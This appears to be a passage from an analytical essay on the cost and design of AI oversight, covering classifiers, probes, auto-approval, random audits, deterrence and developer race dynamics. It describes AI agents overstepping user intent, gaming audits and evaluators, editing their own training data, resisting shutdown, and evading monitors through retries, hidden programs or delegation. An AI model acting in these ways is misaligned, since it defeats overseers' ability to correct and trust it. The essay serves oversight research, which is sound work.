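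Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the share of rounds in which the agent asks can fall toward zero as it gains experience, while its performance approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn rewards, assuming that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. A firm can't easily check whether these conditions hold for its own agents. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable guide to danger, so asking about unfamiliar actions works best alongside a judgement of stakes.

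If the reporter is truthful, the filter can be a set of screening questions. "Could this do serious harm?" is too vague to be one of the narrow questions that Christiano and colleagues have in mind, but software could ask several precise ones, such as "Will anyone be injured?" and "Will this destroy the only copy of any file?" A person would spend time on the action only if an answer was "yes". If each answer takes 2% as much computation as predicting the action's outcome, five screening questions add 10% to that computation.

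### When only the system knows the stakes

People know what deletion does, so they can see that deleting a database is dangerous. But a SmartVault plan might move a hundred actuators in a pattern nobody can follow, and only the predictor would represent the outcome. The overseer would then have to rely on the system under review to decide whether the plan needs review.

Anthropic avoids relying on its agent by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect the verdict. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. But without this material, the classifier lacks useful facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user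 never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or made it up.

A truthful reporter would make the system's own information safe to use. The overseer could ask what the hundred actuators will do to the diamond, or where the agent got the name of the job. This would remove the part of the circularity that comes from deception.

An honest reporter can still be wrong about the stakes, because it can pass on only what the system has learned. Anthropic describes agents that misjudge how far an action's effects will spread, for example by treating a shared resource as one used only for testing. If the predictor wrongly represents a shared database as a test copy, the reporter will truthfully pass on the prediction that no customer will lose data. Checks that don't depend on the predictor, such as looking up who else uses the database, can catch some of these errors.

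### Probes for high-stakes conversations

The nearest existing equivalent to a screening question that takes little compute is an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model works. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used synthetic examples to train probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical notes, conversations involving software tools, and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

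Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation chosen at random, the probe scored the high-stakes one higher more than 91% of the time on average. It performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. It needed roughly a millionth of the computation because it reuses activations the model being monitored has already computed.

That score is less impressive when false alarms have to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A probe with these rates would let the firm with 1,000 agents use only 12 reviewers, but it would miss 114 of the 200 high-stakes actions every hour.

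McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using the probe as a first stage. It sends the cases it is least certain about to a larger model, and the system averages the two scores. With one larger model, checking 40% of cases this way worked as well as having that model check every case alone. Probes also improved noticeably after training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used.

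Some of the failures were simple. The probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" because of the word "emergency". It gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when that request followed one for a Barcelona itinerary. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the labels, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may therefore have learned what GPT-4o would call high-stakes. This is a mild form of the problem with ARC's dishonest reporter.

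### Two-stage classifiers

Anthropic has used a similar design on real traffic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had separate classifiers for users' requests and the model's answers. That system increased computation by 23.7% and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

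Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a probe that screens every exchange and a larger classifier that checks only those the probe flags. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one uses only a little computation, whereas a refusal would annoy a user.

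The table gives their comparison of four designs. They paid people to attack each system and counted the serious weaknesses these people found.

| Design | Computation, compared with the earlier design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
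| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1% when protecting Claude Opus 4, well below the 10% tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Having two stages explains only part of the reduction, since a newer, more efficient classifier accounts for a threefold reduction by itself.

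The evidence on safety and refusals is less clear than the evidence on cost. Testers found only one weakness in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, we would expect about 1.7, so the difference in rates could easily be chance. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is measured from the 0.38% rate in 2025. In the comparison above, the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

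These classifiers look for one well-defined kind of harm and decide without human involvement. A firm's filter would have to recognise many kinds of harm in ordinary business, where the boundary is less clear. The classifiers screen everything with only 1% overhead, but this doesn't show that a general filter would be as accurate.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode covers more varied actions. Users had been approving 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

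Auto mode applies the fixed list first, then allows edits inside the project. It sends every other action to a language model, which quickly decides whether to block it, with instructions to block if in doubt. The model reasons through the case and decides again only if its first answer is to block. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, uses a similar order and reports that only a small share of actions need its classifier.

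Anthropic tested the quick check and the full process on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

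If the firm with 1,000 agents had the same rates and sent every blocked action to a person, it would need about 71 reviewers with the quick check alone and about three with the full process. At $60 an hour per reviewer, the quick check alone would cost roughly $4,050 more an hour and catch about 10% more of the dangerous actions. Under the decision rule, even with perfect reviewers, the larger staff is worth paying for only if dangerous actions would otherwise do more than about $39,000 of damage an hour.

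When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry instead of an interruption, which matters because even a 0.4% false-alarm rate gives a session of 200 harmless actions a 55% chance of at least one. But retries can also help a dangerous action get through if the classifier is inconsistent. Cursor looks for cases that its classifier allows six times out of ten, and at that rate an agent would have an 84% chance of approval within two attempts.

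Some later evidence favors auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

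### Small harms that add up

A filter applied to each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Christiano warned about this in his work on low-stakes alignment, and Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible has the same limitation, because it is based on each action in isolation. If each routine action at the firm has an expected harm of ten cents, none comes near the $5 needed to justify a review, but together they do $2,000 of damage an hour, or more than $17 million a year.

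The firm could keep a running total of each agent's estimated harm and review the agent's recent work whenever the total reaches $5. At ten cents an action, this happens every 50 actions, or every two and a half hours. If five questions about the combined effect are enough, the 1,000 agents need about 17 more reviewers. The scheme is affordable, but it works only if someone can estimate the small harms and they add up. They may not add up if, for example, an agent weakens one safeguard a day and does no measurable harm until the last one fails.

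In such cases the overseer can ask the reporter about the state of the world instead of the latest action. The true answer to "Who can open the vault now?" will be different after the locks have changed, even if each change was minor. The overseer would ask on a schedule, and one round of questions could cover the work of every agent.

Monitors already look at longer stretches of work. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did in a session) from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, which went to human reviewers, and many of those came from deliberate tests. The system flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but both the system and employees could also have missed other problems. A monitor that waits to see more of a session can recognise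 more patterns but has less chance to stop an irreversible action.

### Danger in a routine-looking step

An action can also be high-stakes without looking it. An agent might write a harmful program into an ordinary project file, which auto mode allows, and run it later with a harmless-looking command. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge a command by what it will do, so the classifier considers the program's contents when the agent tries to run it. The classifier also treats a chain of commands as one action.

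Delegation creates a similar problem. When one agent gives work to another, the instructions the second agent receives look like a request from the user, even if the user never wanted the work done. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

Each of these measures responds to a disguise that somebody has already thought of. Screening questions to a truthful reporter would be more general, because they are about an action's effects rather than its appearance. They would catch the hidden program wherever the agent stored it, provided the predictor foresaw what the program would do. But they can't catch a kind of harm that nobody put on the list of questions.

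### Pressure to raise fewer alarms

People notice a false alarm right away because work stops and someone has to deal with it, but they often don't notice a missed high-stakes action until much later. Whoever maintains the filter will therefore hear many complaints about false alarms and few about misses, and may keep adjusting it to flag fewer actions until the complaints stop.

Some of this adjustment is reasonable, since reviewers who face fewer false alarms may stay more alert. Adjustment also doesn't always trade one error for the other. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. On previously unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

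Where the trade-off is real, the decision rule is a better way to set the threshold than the number of complaints. If a review costs $4 and reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions, the filter should flag every action with an expected harm above $5, even if most of the alarms are false. To check that the filter does this, the firm also has to examine a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm, because the record of alarms doesn't include what the filter missed.

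## Is it enough to question a random sample?

The firm could replace the filter with random sampling instead of only using a sample to test it. It could pick some actions at random, question those fully and let the rest go ahead. Or it could review every plan but ask only a few questions about each, drawn at random from a long list.

### The chance of catching a bad action

Suppose the overseer questions each action with probability *s*, and the system takes *k* bad actions. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

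1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

The table applies this to the firm with 1,000 agents and their 20,000 actions an hour.

| Share of actions questioned | Reviewers needed | Chance of catching at least one: 1 bad action | 10 bad actions | 100 bad actions | 300 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 42 | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 84 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

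With nine reviewers instead of 833, the firm will almost certainly discover a bad habit that its agents repeat hundreds of times, but it will discover it late. At a 1% sampling rate, the first bad action the overseer catches is on average the hundredth, after 99 others have gone ahead. If two actions an hour are bad, that takes 50 hours, compared with five hours for a 10% sample.

A clean sample also puts a likely upper limit on how common bad actions are. If 300 randomly chosen actions include no bad ones, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all actions are bad. After 3,000 clean reviews, the limit falls to about 0.1%. These limits hold however many actions the agents take, so a firm that doubles its agents can stay equally confident without hiring more reviewers. But the same rate of bad actions would do twice the harm, because 0.1% of 20,000 actions an hour is 20,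 and 0.1% of 40,000 is 40.

All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad action they question. If they recognise only a share *d* of them, *s* in the formula becomes *s* × *d*. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers were equally unreliable, the agents would have to take about 2,200 bad actions, not 300, before a 1% sample had a 95% chance of catching one.

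### Low stakes and continual retraining

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* sets out conditions under which late discovery doesn't matter. It assumes that no small number of decisions matters much. If so, developers need to care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than the time they take to collect new data and retrain it. They can measure that average well with a random sample.

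The developers must also keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces, so that they don't have to foresee every difficult case. When the firm's agents move to a new kind of work, they may behave badly for a while, but they improve as judgements of that work enter the training data. Since each decision matters little, these bad periods do little harm in total.

Retraining can correct the system only if the system can't stop the retraining. Christiano therefore requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize control of resources from people.

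The judgements have to be right as well. Christiano claims that if developers could score each decision by its true expected value, ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough in a low-stakes setting. A truthful reporter helps the overseer get closer to that score, though the overseer's score still depends on which questions they ask.

Finally, training has to find a system that does well by those scores. The argument's mathematical guarantee covers only convex problems, in which any path of steady improvement leads to the best solution, and training a neural network isn't one of them. Christiano expects training to work anyway, partly because any weakness in the training method would hold back the unaligned benchmark too.

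Christiano doesn't propose a sampling rate, but his argument requires only an estimate of each decision's value that is right on average, and a random sample can provide one. However, sampling makes the estimates noisier. If the overseer judges 1% of decisions, each judgement has to represent 100 decisions, which makes the variance of the estimates about 100 times as large. The guaranteed limit on the system's total shortfall then becomes about ten times as large, by the standard mathematics, but the average loss per decision still shrinks over time.

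Speed makes the first premise harder to satisfy. The firm's agents take 480,000 actions a day. Even if no single action can lose more than $20, they could lose up to $9.6 million before the firm corrects them if it retrains them daily. Hourly retraining would reduce this to $400,000. The worst case is unlikely, but agents that run copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Agents that work twice as fast need retraining twice as often to keep the stakes the same.

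Recent evidence on learned evaluators suggests that existing techniques don't mostly solve the low-stakes problem, contrary to what one later commenter on Christiano's post thought. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to earn high scores from two learned evaluators, and used stronger models to measure the true quality of the answers. Between 41% and 66% of the improvement in score didn't reflect an improvement in quality. Under one evaluator, the models learned to invent details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, and did so in at least 97% of tests. Neither evaluator checked facts, so further training on its scores wouldn't have corrected the models. Judgements based on true answers would remove this particular fault.

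### Why one irreversible action breaks the argument

Suppose one of the day's 480,000 actions does $10 million of damage and the rest do none. The true average loss is about $21 per action. A 1% sample misses the destructive action 99% of the time and gives an estimate of zero. The other 1% of the time, it gives an estimate of about $2,083 per action. Over many such days the estimates average out to the true loss, but each day's estimate is either zero or 100 times too high.

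A perfect estimate wouldn't help much either, because retraining changes only the system's future decisions. Christiano's bound is proportional to the largest possible loss from one decision. That loss has risen from $20 to $10 million, so the guaranteed limit on the shortfall is 500,000 times as large, which is too high to be of any use to the firm.

Some actions are high-stakes because they undermine retraining. If an agent gives itself permission to edit its own training data, the overseer's later judgements may no longer have any effect, even if nobody loses money immediately.

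The firm can therefore rely on sampling only for the actions that remain after it has picked out the high-stakes ones. The filter from the earlier example requires about 24 reviewers, and adding a 1% sample of the unflagged actions would bring the total to about 33.

### Deterrence

Besides revealing bad actions, sampling might prevent them, if the risk of a check makes them not worth taking. Economists have studied this idea since 1968, when Gary Becker modeled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment.

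Suppose an agent gains *g* from a bad action if nobody checks it, and loses *L* if someone does. The expected gain is

(1 − *s*) × *g* − *s* × *L*

This is negative, and the agent does better to behave, when

*s* > *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the loss from getting caught equals the gain from success, the overseer has to check more than half of all actions. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives this threshold as *g*/*p*, where *g* is the gain and the penalty *p* includes losing that gain.

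Detection depends on bad actions being repeated, whereas a sufficient threat prevents even the first. In principle, deterrence could therefore prevent a single irreversible action.

In practice the threat is weakest in that case, because the gain may be enormous. Suppose an ordinary bad action brings a gain of 1 and the penalty for getting caught is 99, so that the threshold for deterrence is a 1% sample. For an action that brings a gain of 1,000, the threshold rises to 91%. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the example of someone who steals nuclear material a little at a time. The last theft is worth the most, because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. An AI system that could seize control of its own oversight would be in a similar position, since success would also free it from any later penalty.

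### Inspectors who stop inspecting

The threshold assumes that the overseer actually checks at the rate *s*. In an inspection game, the standard model of this conflict, the inspector also decides whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check costs $2.50 and catching a bad action is worth $250 to the inspector. Checking then pays only while more than 1% of actions are bad. If bad actions become rarer than that, the inspector stops checking, bad actions become profitable again, and their number rises.

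The only equilibrium has exactly 1% bad actions, whatever the penalty. If the penalty doubles, inspectors check half as often. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the central paradox of the game. They simulated populations of limited size, in which people copy whoever is doing better, and found that high penalties could eliminate violations. But when inspectors were extremely scarce relative to the people they checked, the penalty again made no difference. Overseers of fast AI systems are also scarce, so penalties might fail there too, but AI systems learn differently from these simulated people.

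The same problem arises if the overseer is a trained model. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a "solver" that writes code and an "auditor" that tries to write a test the code will fail. Stronger penalties make the solver more careful, so the auditor has fewer faults to find and training rewards it less for looking. When a controller kept choosing among eight sets of rewards as the two models changed, the solver's share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards.

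Each version had only one training run, and the solver could decline to answer. On a separate set of programming problems, it made fewer mistakes than a solver trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems because it declined so often. The experiment therefore shows that changing the rewards can make a solver more careful while reducing the amount of useful work it does.

An overseer can avoid the paradox by committing to a rate of checks and keeping to it even after finding nothing wrong. Von Stengel proves a version of this for an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule in advance, the other party obeys the rules while inspections remain.

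That last condition matters. Suppose an inspector can make only one inspection in two days, and the penalty for being caught cheating equals the gain from cheating undetected. The inspector's best schedule is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise on the second. But if the inspector comes on the first day, the other party knows there will be no inspection on the second. The firm can avoid this problem by giving each action an independent 1% chance of review, so that one review never makes another less likely. Its reviewers' workload will then vary a little from hour to hour.

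### Would an AI system be deterred?

An AI system has no money to lose in a fine, so *L* has to be something else that affects its behavior, which could be a penalty in training. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that training makes a behavior more likely, whether or not the model ever thinks about rewards. A model deterred in this way has learned to act as if it feared a penalty, without actually fearing one.

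By Becker's reasoning, a 1% chance of a $100 fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a $10 fine. But a model that learns from experience may have few chances to learn from a rare fine. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving most answers the evaluator's score and auditing a random share. An audited answer received a score for its true quality, minus a fine if the evaluator had overrated it by too much. They varied how often they audited while keeping the expected fine the same.

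Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, which were barely better than none. When the audit rate rose from 2% to 20%, the share of comparisons in which independent AI judges preferred the model's answers rose by about four percentage points. Deterrence may not explain all of this gain, because each audit also replaces a misleading score with an accurate one. But both explanations favor frequent checks, so a developer shouldn't expect a severe penalty to make up for a very small sample.

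The other possibility is that a model reads about the penalty and takes it into account. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) told two models that their bonus and "continued employment" depended on success, and found no detectable effect on their performance in 60 tasks. But both models already did nearly perfectly on three of the four kinds of task, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spelled out the payoffs for honest and misleading reports, and five commercial models almost always chose the report with the higher payoff. Models may respond to exact payoffs and ignore vague threats, but neither experiment involved a penalty that the model would really suffer.

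The overseer also has to set *s* without knowing *g*. A firm can estimate what a dishonest employee gains from theft, but a model's "gain" is whatever its training reinforced, which may have no monetary value. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of the bad actions they review, the condition becomes *s* × *d* > *g*/(*g* + *L*). With reviewers who catch 13.6%, a 1% sample deters only if the loss from getting caught is more than about 734 times the gain, compared with 99 times for perfect reviewers. A truthful reporter would raise *d* by making a bad action hard to miss once the overseer asked about it.

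A larger *L* can also be dangerous. Su warns that if continued operation becomes valuable to a capable agent, shutdown becomes a loss, and the agent may learn to protect itself from it. The threat meant to prevent bad behavior would then give the agent a reason to evade the overseer.

### Audits that the agent can't predict

If the firm checked every hundredth action, an agent that noticed the pattern would know which actions would go unchecked. Su argues that "predictable audits are equivalent to no audit for a gaming agent", so Su's design for personal AI agents, which run for months with their own accounts and memory, includes an audit scheduler. Within a fixed budget, the scheduler selects the checks, such as a test program or a second model, that add the most detection for their cost. It then randomises which of the agent's claims they examine.

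To estimate the strength of several checks together, the scheduler uses the formula

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)…

where each *s* is the chance that one check detects a false claim. Checks that detect 50%, 40% and 30% of false claims detect 79% between them. This assumes that they fail independently. If all three overlook the same claims, the combined figure could be as low as 50%.

Su's simulation doesn't test the value of unpredictability. The complete design reduced the share of claims that were false from 33% to 11.5%, but removing verification raised it only to 13.7%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the design. The simulated agent also doesn't adapt to the audit schedule, and Su leaves that problem to future work.

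Wang and colleagues report what they call a first sign that models adapt. In one version of their experiment, they audited an answer whenever one evaluator scored it much higher than another did. After training, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold. Tax economists see the same pattern when people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins.

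Random audits did as much good per audit as these targeted ones, and their cost stayed steady as the model changed. This result isn't a reason for the firm to stop giving priority to high-stakes actions, because Wang and colleagues targeted answers that looked overrated rather than those that could do the most harm.

Zhang and colleagues show how an agent can influence which checks it faces. They asked models to report how much each part of a question had affected their answer, then changed some parts to see whether the answer changed too. When checks are limited, it is natural to check the parts that a model reports as important. But a few checks measure influence only roughly, so even an honest report loses some points for error. A model can avoid this loss by reporting every influence as zero, because then no parts are checked.

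Their remedy is to reserve some checks for parts chosen without regard to the report. If the verifier can check one of five parts and picks at random a fifth of the time, every part has at least a 4% chance of being checked. The rest of the time, the verifier can check whichever part the report points to. An overseer could use the same rule for plans, because even if the reporter is truthful, the system that proposes a plan might describe it in a way that draws attention away from its dangerous part.

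Unpredictability matters only when the overseer checks some actions and not others. If the overseer questions every transfer above $10,000, an agent gains nothing from knowing this unless it can split a large transfer into small ones.

### Sampling the questions about one plan

The second proposal reviews every plan, but briefly. If a share *f* of the possible questions would reveal a flaw, and the overseer asks *q* of them at random, the chance of finding the flaw is about

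1 − (1 − *f*)^*q*

Asking five random questions will reveal a problem with an AI's action about 10% of the time if one answer in 50 would expose it, and about 97% of the time if half the answers would.

Whether a random sample is enough therefore depends on how many answers the flaw affects. If someone has swapped the SmartVault's diamond for a fake, many questions will reveal it: whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether anyone has moved it, whether anyone has entered the vault, whether the object on display is glass. An injured watchman may affect only one answer. To have a 95% chance of finding that answer among 50 questions, the overseer has to ask 48 of them, only two fewer than the full list.

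With the same total number of questions, the overseer could ask five of the 50 questions, chosen at random, about every plan, or all 50 about one plan in ten. If only one answer reveals the flaw, both methods catch it 10% of the time. If half the answers reveal it, asking five questions about every plan catches it 97% of the time, while asking all 50 about one plan in ten still catches it 10% of the time. By this measure, spreading the questions out is always at least as good. But questioning fewer plans more thoroughly reduces the time the overseer spends understanding plans before asking anything, and leaves more room to follow up a worrying answer.

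Sampled questions also work better against a flaw that recurs. If the overseer has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in each plan, it has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 29 plans. That helps if each plan wastes a small amount of money, but not if the first plan loses all the money.

### Proofs in which one error spreads

Mathematicians have found a way to make random questions reliable, at least for formal proofs. One false step among a million can ruin an ordinary proof, and a reader who checks five steps at random will almost certainly miss it. But the proof can be rewritten as a probabilistically checkable proof. If the claim is false, every attempt at such a proof contains errors in so many places that a few random checks have a good chance of finding one.

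The basic method is to add redundancy. Take a list of 50 numbers, draw the simplest smooth curve (a polynomial) that passes through all of them, and record the curve's height at 5,000 points. Two different such curves can meet at no more than 49 points, so if someone changes even one of the 50 numbers, at least 4,951 of the 5,000 heights change. Comparing the height at a single random point with the correct record would then reveal the change more than 99% of the time.

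Someone checking a proof has no correct record to compare it with, so the full construction adds more redundancy. A few random positions are then enough to test both whether the proof is properly encoded and whether it supports the claim. A correct proof always passes, while a false claim fails with at least some fixed probability, say one half, however long the proof is. A false claim then has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent rounds. Any claim with an ordinary proof that a computer can check in a reasonable time also has a proof of this kind.

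Ordinary plans don't have this structure, because most facts about an outcome are separate from each other. The watchman's injury doesn't change the true answers about the diamond, the doors or the cameras. A developer can't create the structure by encoding the plan, either. Encoding would spread an error in the plan's text across the whole record, but the text may contain no error, because the harm lies in what the plan will do.

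To use a probabilistically checkable proof, the system would have to prove a precise statement, such as "this plan injures nobody", from agreed rules about how the world works. Such proofs are possible for some software, where engineers can write down exactly what the program must do, but nobody can write complete enough rules for a vault with thieves, watchmen and weather. Debate doesn't need an error to spread, because an opponent points to the bad step.

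If the reporter is truthful, the overseer has a simpler way to combine many answers into one. The overseer could phrase all 50 questions so that "yes" means trouble, then ask, "Is the answer to any of these questions 'yes'?" One true reply would cover the whole list, including the question about the injured watchman. The reporter might need as much computation as it would to answer the questions separately, so this would mainly save the overseer reading time. If that much computation is affordable, the overseer doesn't need to sample from a fixed list and can use the time saved to think of questions the list left out.

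## Do developers cut review when competitors skip it?

Filters and random samples make review cheaper, but a competitor that skips review still saves the remaining cost. In economic models, developers in this position often cut review, even when all of them would be better off if everyone kept it. The behavior of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 only partly fits these models.

### A game between two developers

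Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar AI agents, and each decides whether to question its agents' plans. Review costs a developer $2 million. If only one developer skips it, that developer's agents are faster and cheaper, and it takes $3 million of business from the other. Each developer that skips review also adds $3 million to each developer's expected losses, because a serious accident would turn customers against AI agents in general.

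The table shows what each developer gains or loses, with A's result first.

| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | −2, −2 | −8, 0 |
| **A skips** | 0, −8 | −6, −6 |

If B reviews, A loses 2 by reviewing and nothing by skipping. If B skips, A loses 8 by reviewing and 6 by skipping. Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it skips, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip and lose 6 each, though they would have lost only 2 each if both had reviewed.

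Skipping pays because a developer bears only half the harm it causes. It saves the review cost *c*, does better against its rival by *g*, and suffers its own share of the harm, *h*. It skips if

*c* + *g* > *h*

In this example, the condition is 2 + 3 > 3. With these values of *c* and *g*, the developers face the dilemma whenever *h* is between 1 and 5. If *h* is below 1, both are better off skipping review. If it is above 5, each would review even if the other didn't.

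A cheaper reporter may not stop developers from skipping review. If the review cost falls from 2 to 1 but a developer that skips review still takes business worth 3, both developers still skip. If the advantage from skipping also halves, to 1.5, each does better by reviewing. A method that saved reviewers' wages but still delayed every plan might reduce the review cost, *c*, but leave most of the advantage from skipping, *g*, because customers would still notice the delay.

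### A race with more than two teams

In the game, each developer either reviews AI actions or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets developers choose any level of safety, and examines how the danger depends on the number of competitors and what they know about each other.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

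Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety because of how a team weighs a small cut in precautions. The cut raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut causes a disaster only if the team wins, and with more rivals, that is less likely. Each team therefore gives less weight to the danger it creates.

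The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for two and five teams when enmity is 1. A high μ means differences in capability matter much more than cutting corners.

| μ | Nobody knows any capability: 2 teams | 5 teams | Each team knows its own: 2 teams | 5 teams | Everyone knows everyone's: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
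| 2 | 0% | 60% | 33% | 67% | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 8% | 33% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At an enmity of 1, five teams become safer than two once μ is above about 7.3.

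Knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. A team that discovers it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose more safety, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

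Full knowledge can carry less risk than partial knowledge. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities, and zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores and sell access to their models, so they are probably closer to full knowledge.

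The burden of review enters the model through μ, the spread of capability divided by the capability a team gives up for complete safety. If complete safety requires giving up half as much, μ doubles. With two teams and full knowledge, raising μ from 2 to 4 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. Making review less burdensome therefore lowers the risk in this model, even when teams still have an incentive to cut review.

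These percentages aren't forecasts. The model describes the last stage of a race to build a system with decisive power better than it describes ordinary competition, because it has a single winner and only the winner's precautions matter. Companies that sell AI agents share a market, so a slower one can lose some customers and stay in business, and an accident at any of them can do harm.

### Falling behind month by month

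A race can also make small delays matter more. If review slows a developer by 10%, it takes a year to do what its rival does in 10.8 months, so it ends the year 1.2 months behind. This assumes that review slows development itself, as it might at a company whose agents do much of its research and have to wait for approval.

How much a 1.2-month delay matters depends on how fast the field is moving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. At that pace, a 1.2-month delay would equal 2.4 months of progress at the old rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks. A 1.2-month delay would then put a developer more than a generation behind.

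The gap also compounds if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose both developers would start at the same speed, but review slows one by 10%. Suppose also that every 12 months' worth of progress, measured at the starting speed, raises a developer's speed by an amount equal to the starting speed. After one year, the developer without review has made 20.6 months' worth of progress and the other has made 17.5, a gap of 3.1 months' worth. After two years, the gap is 16.1 months' worth, compared with 2.4 without the acceleration.

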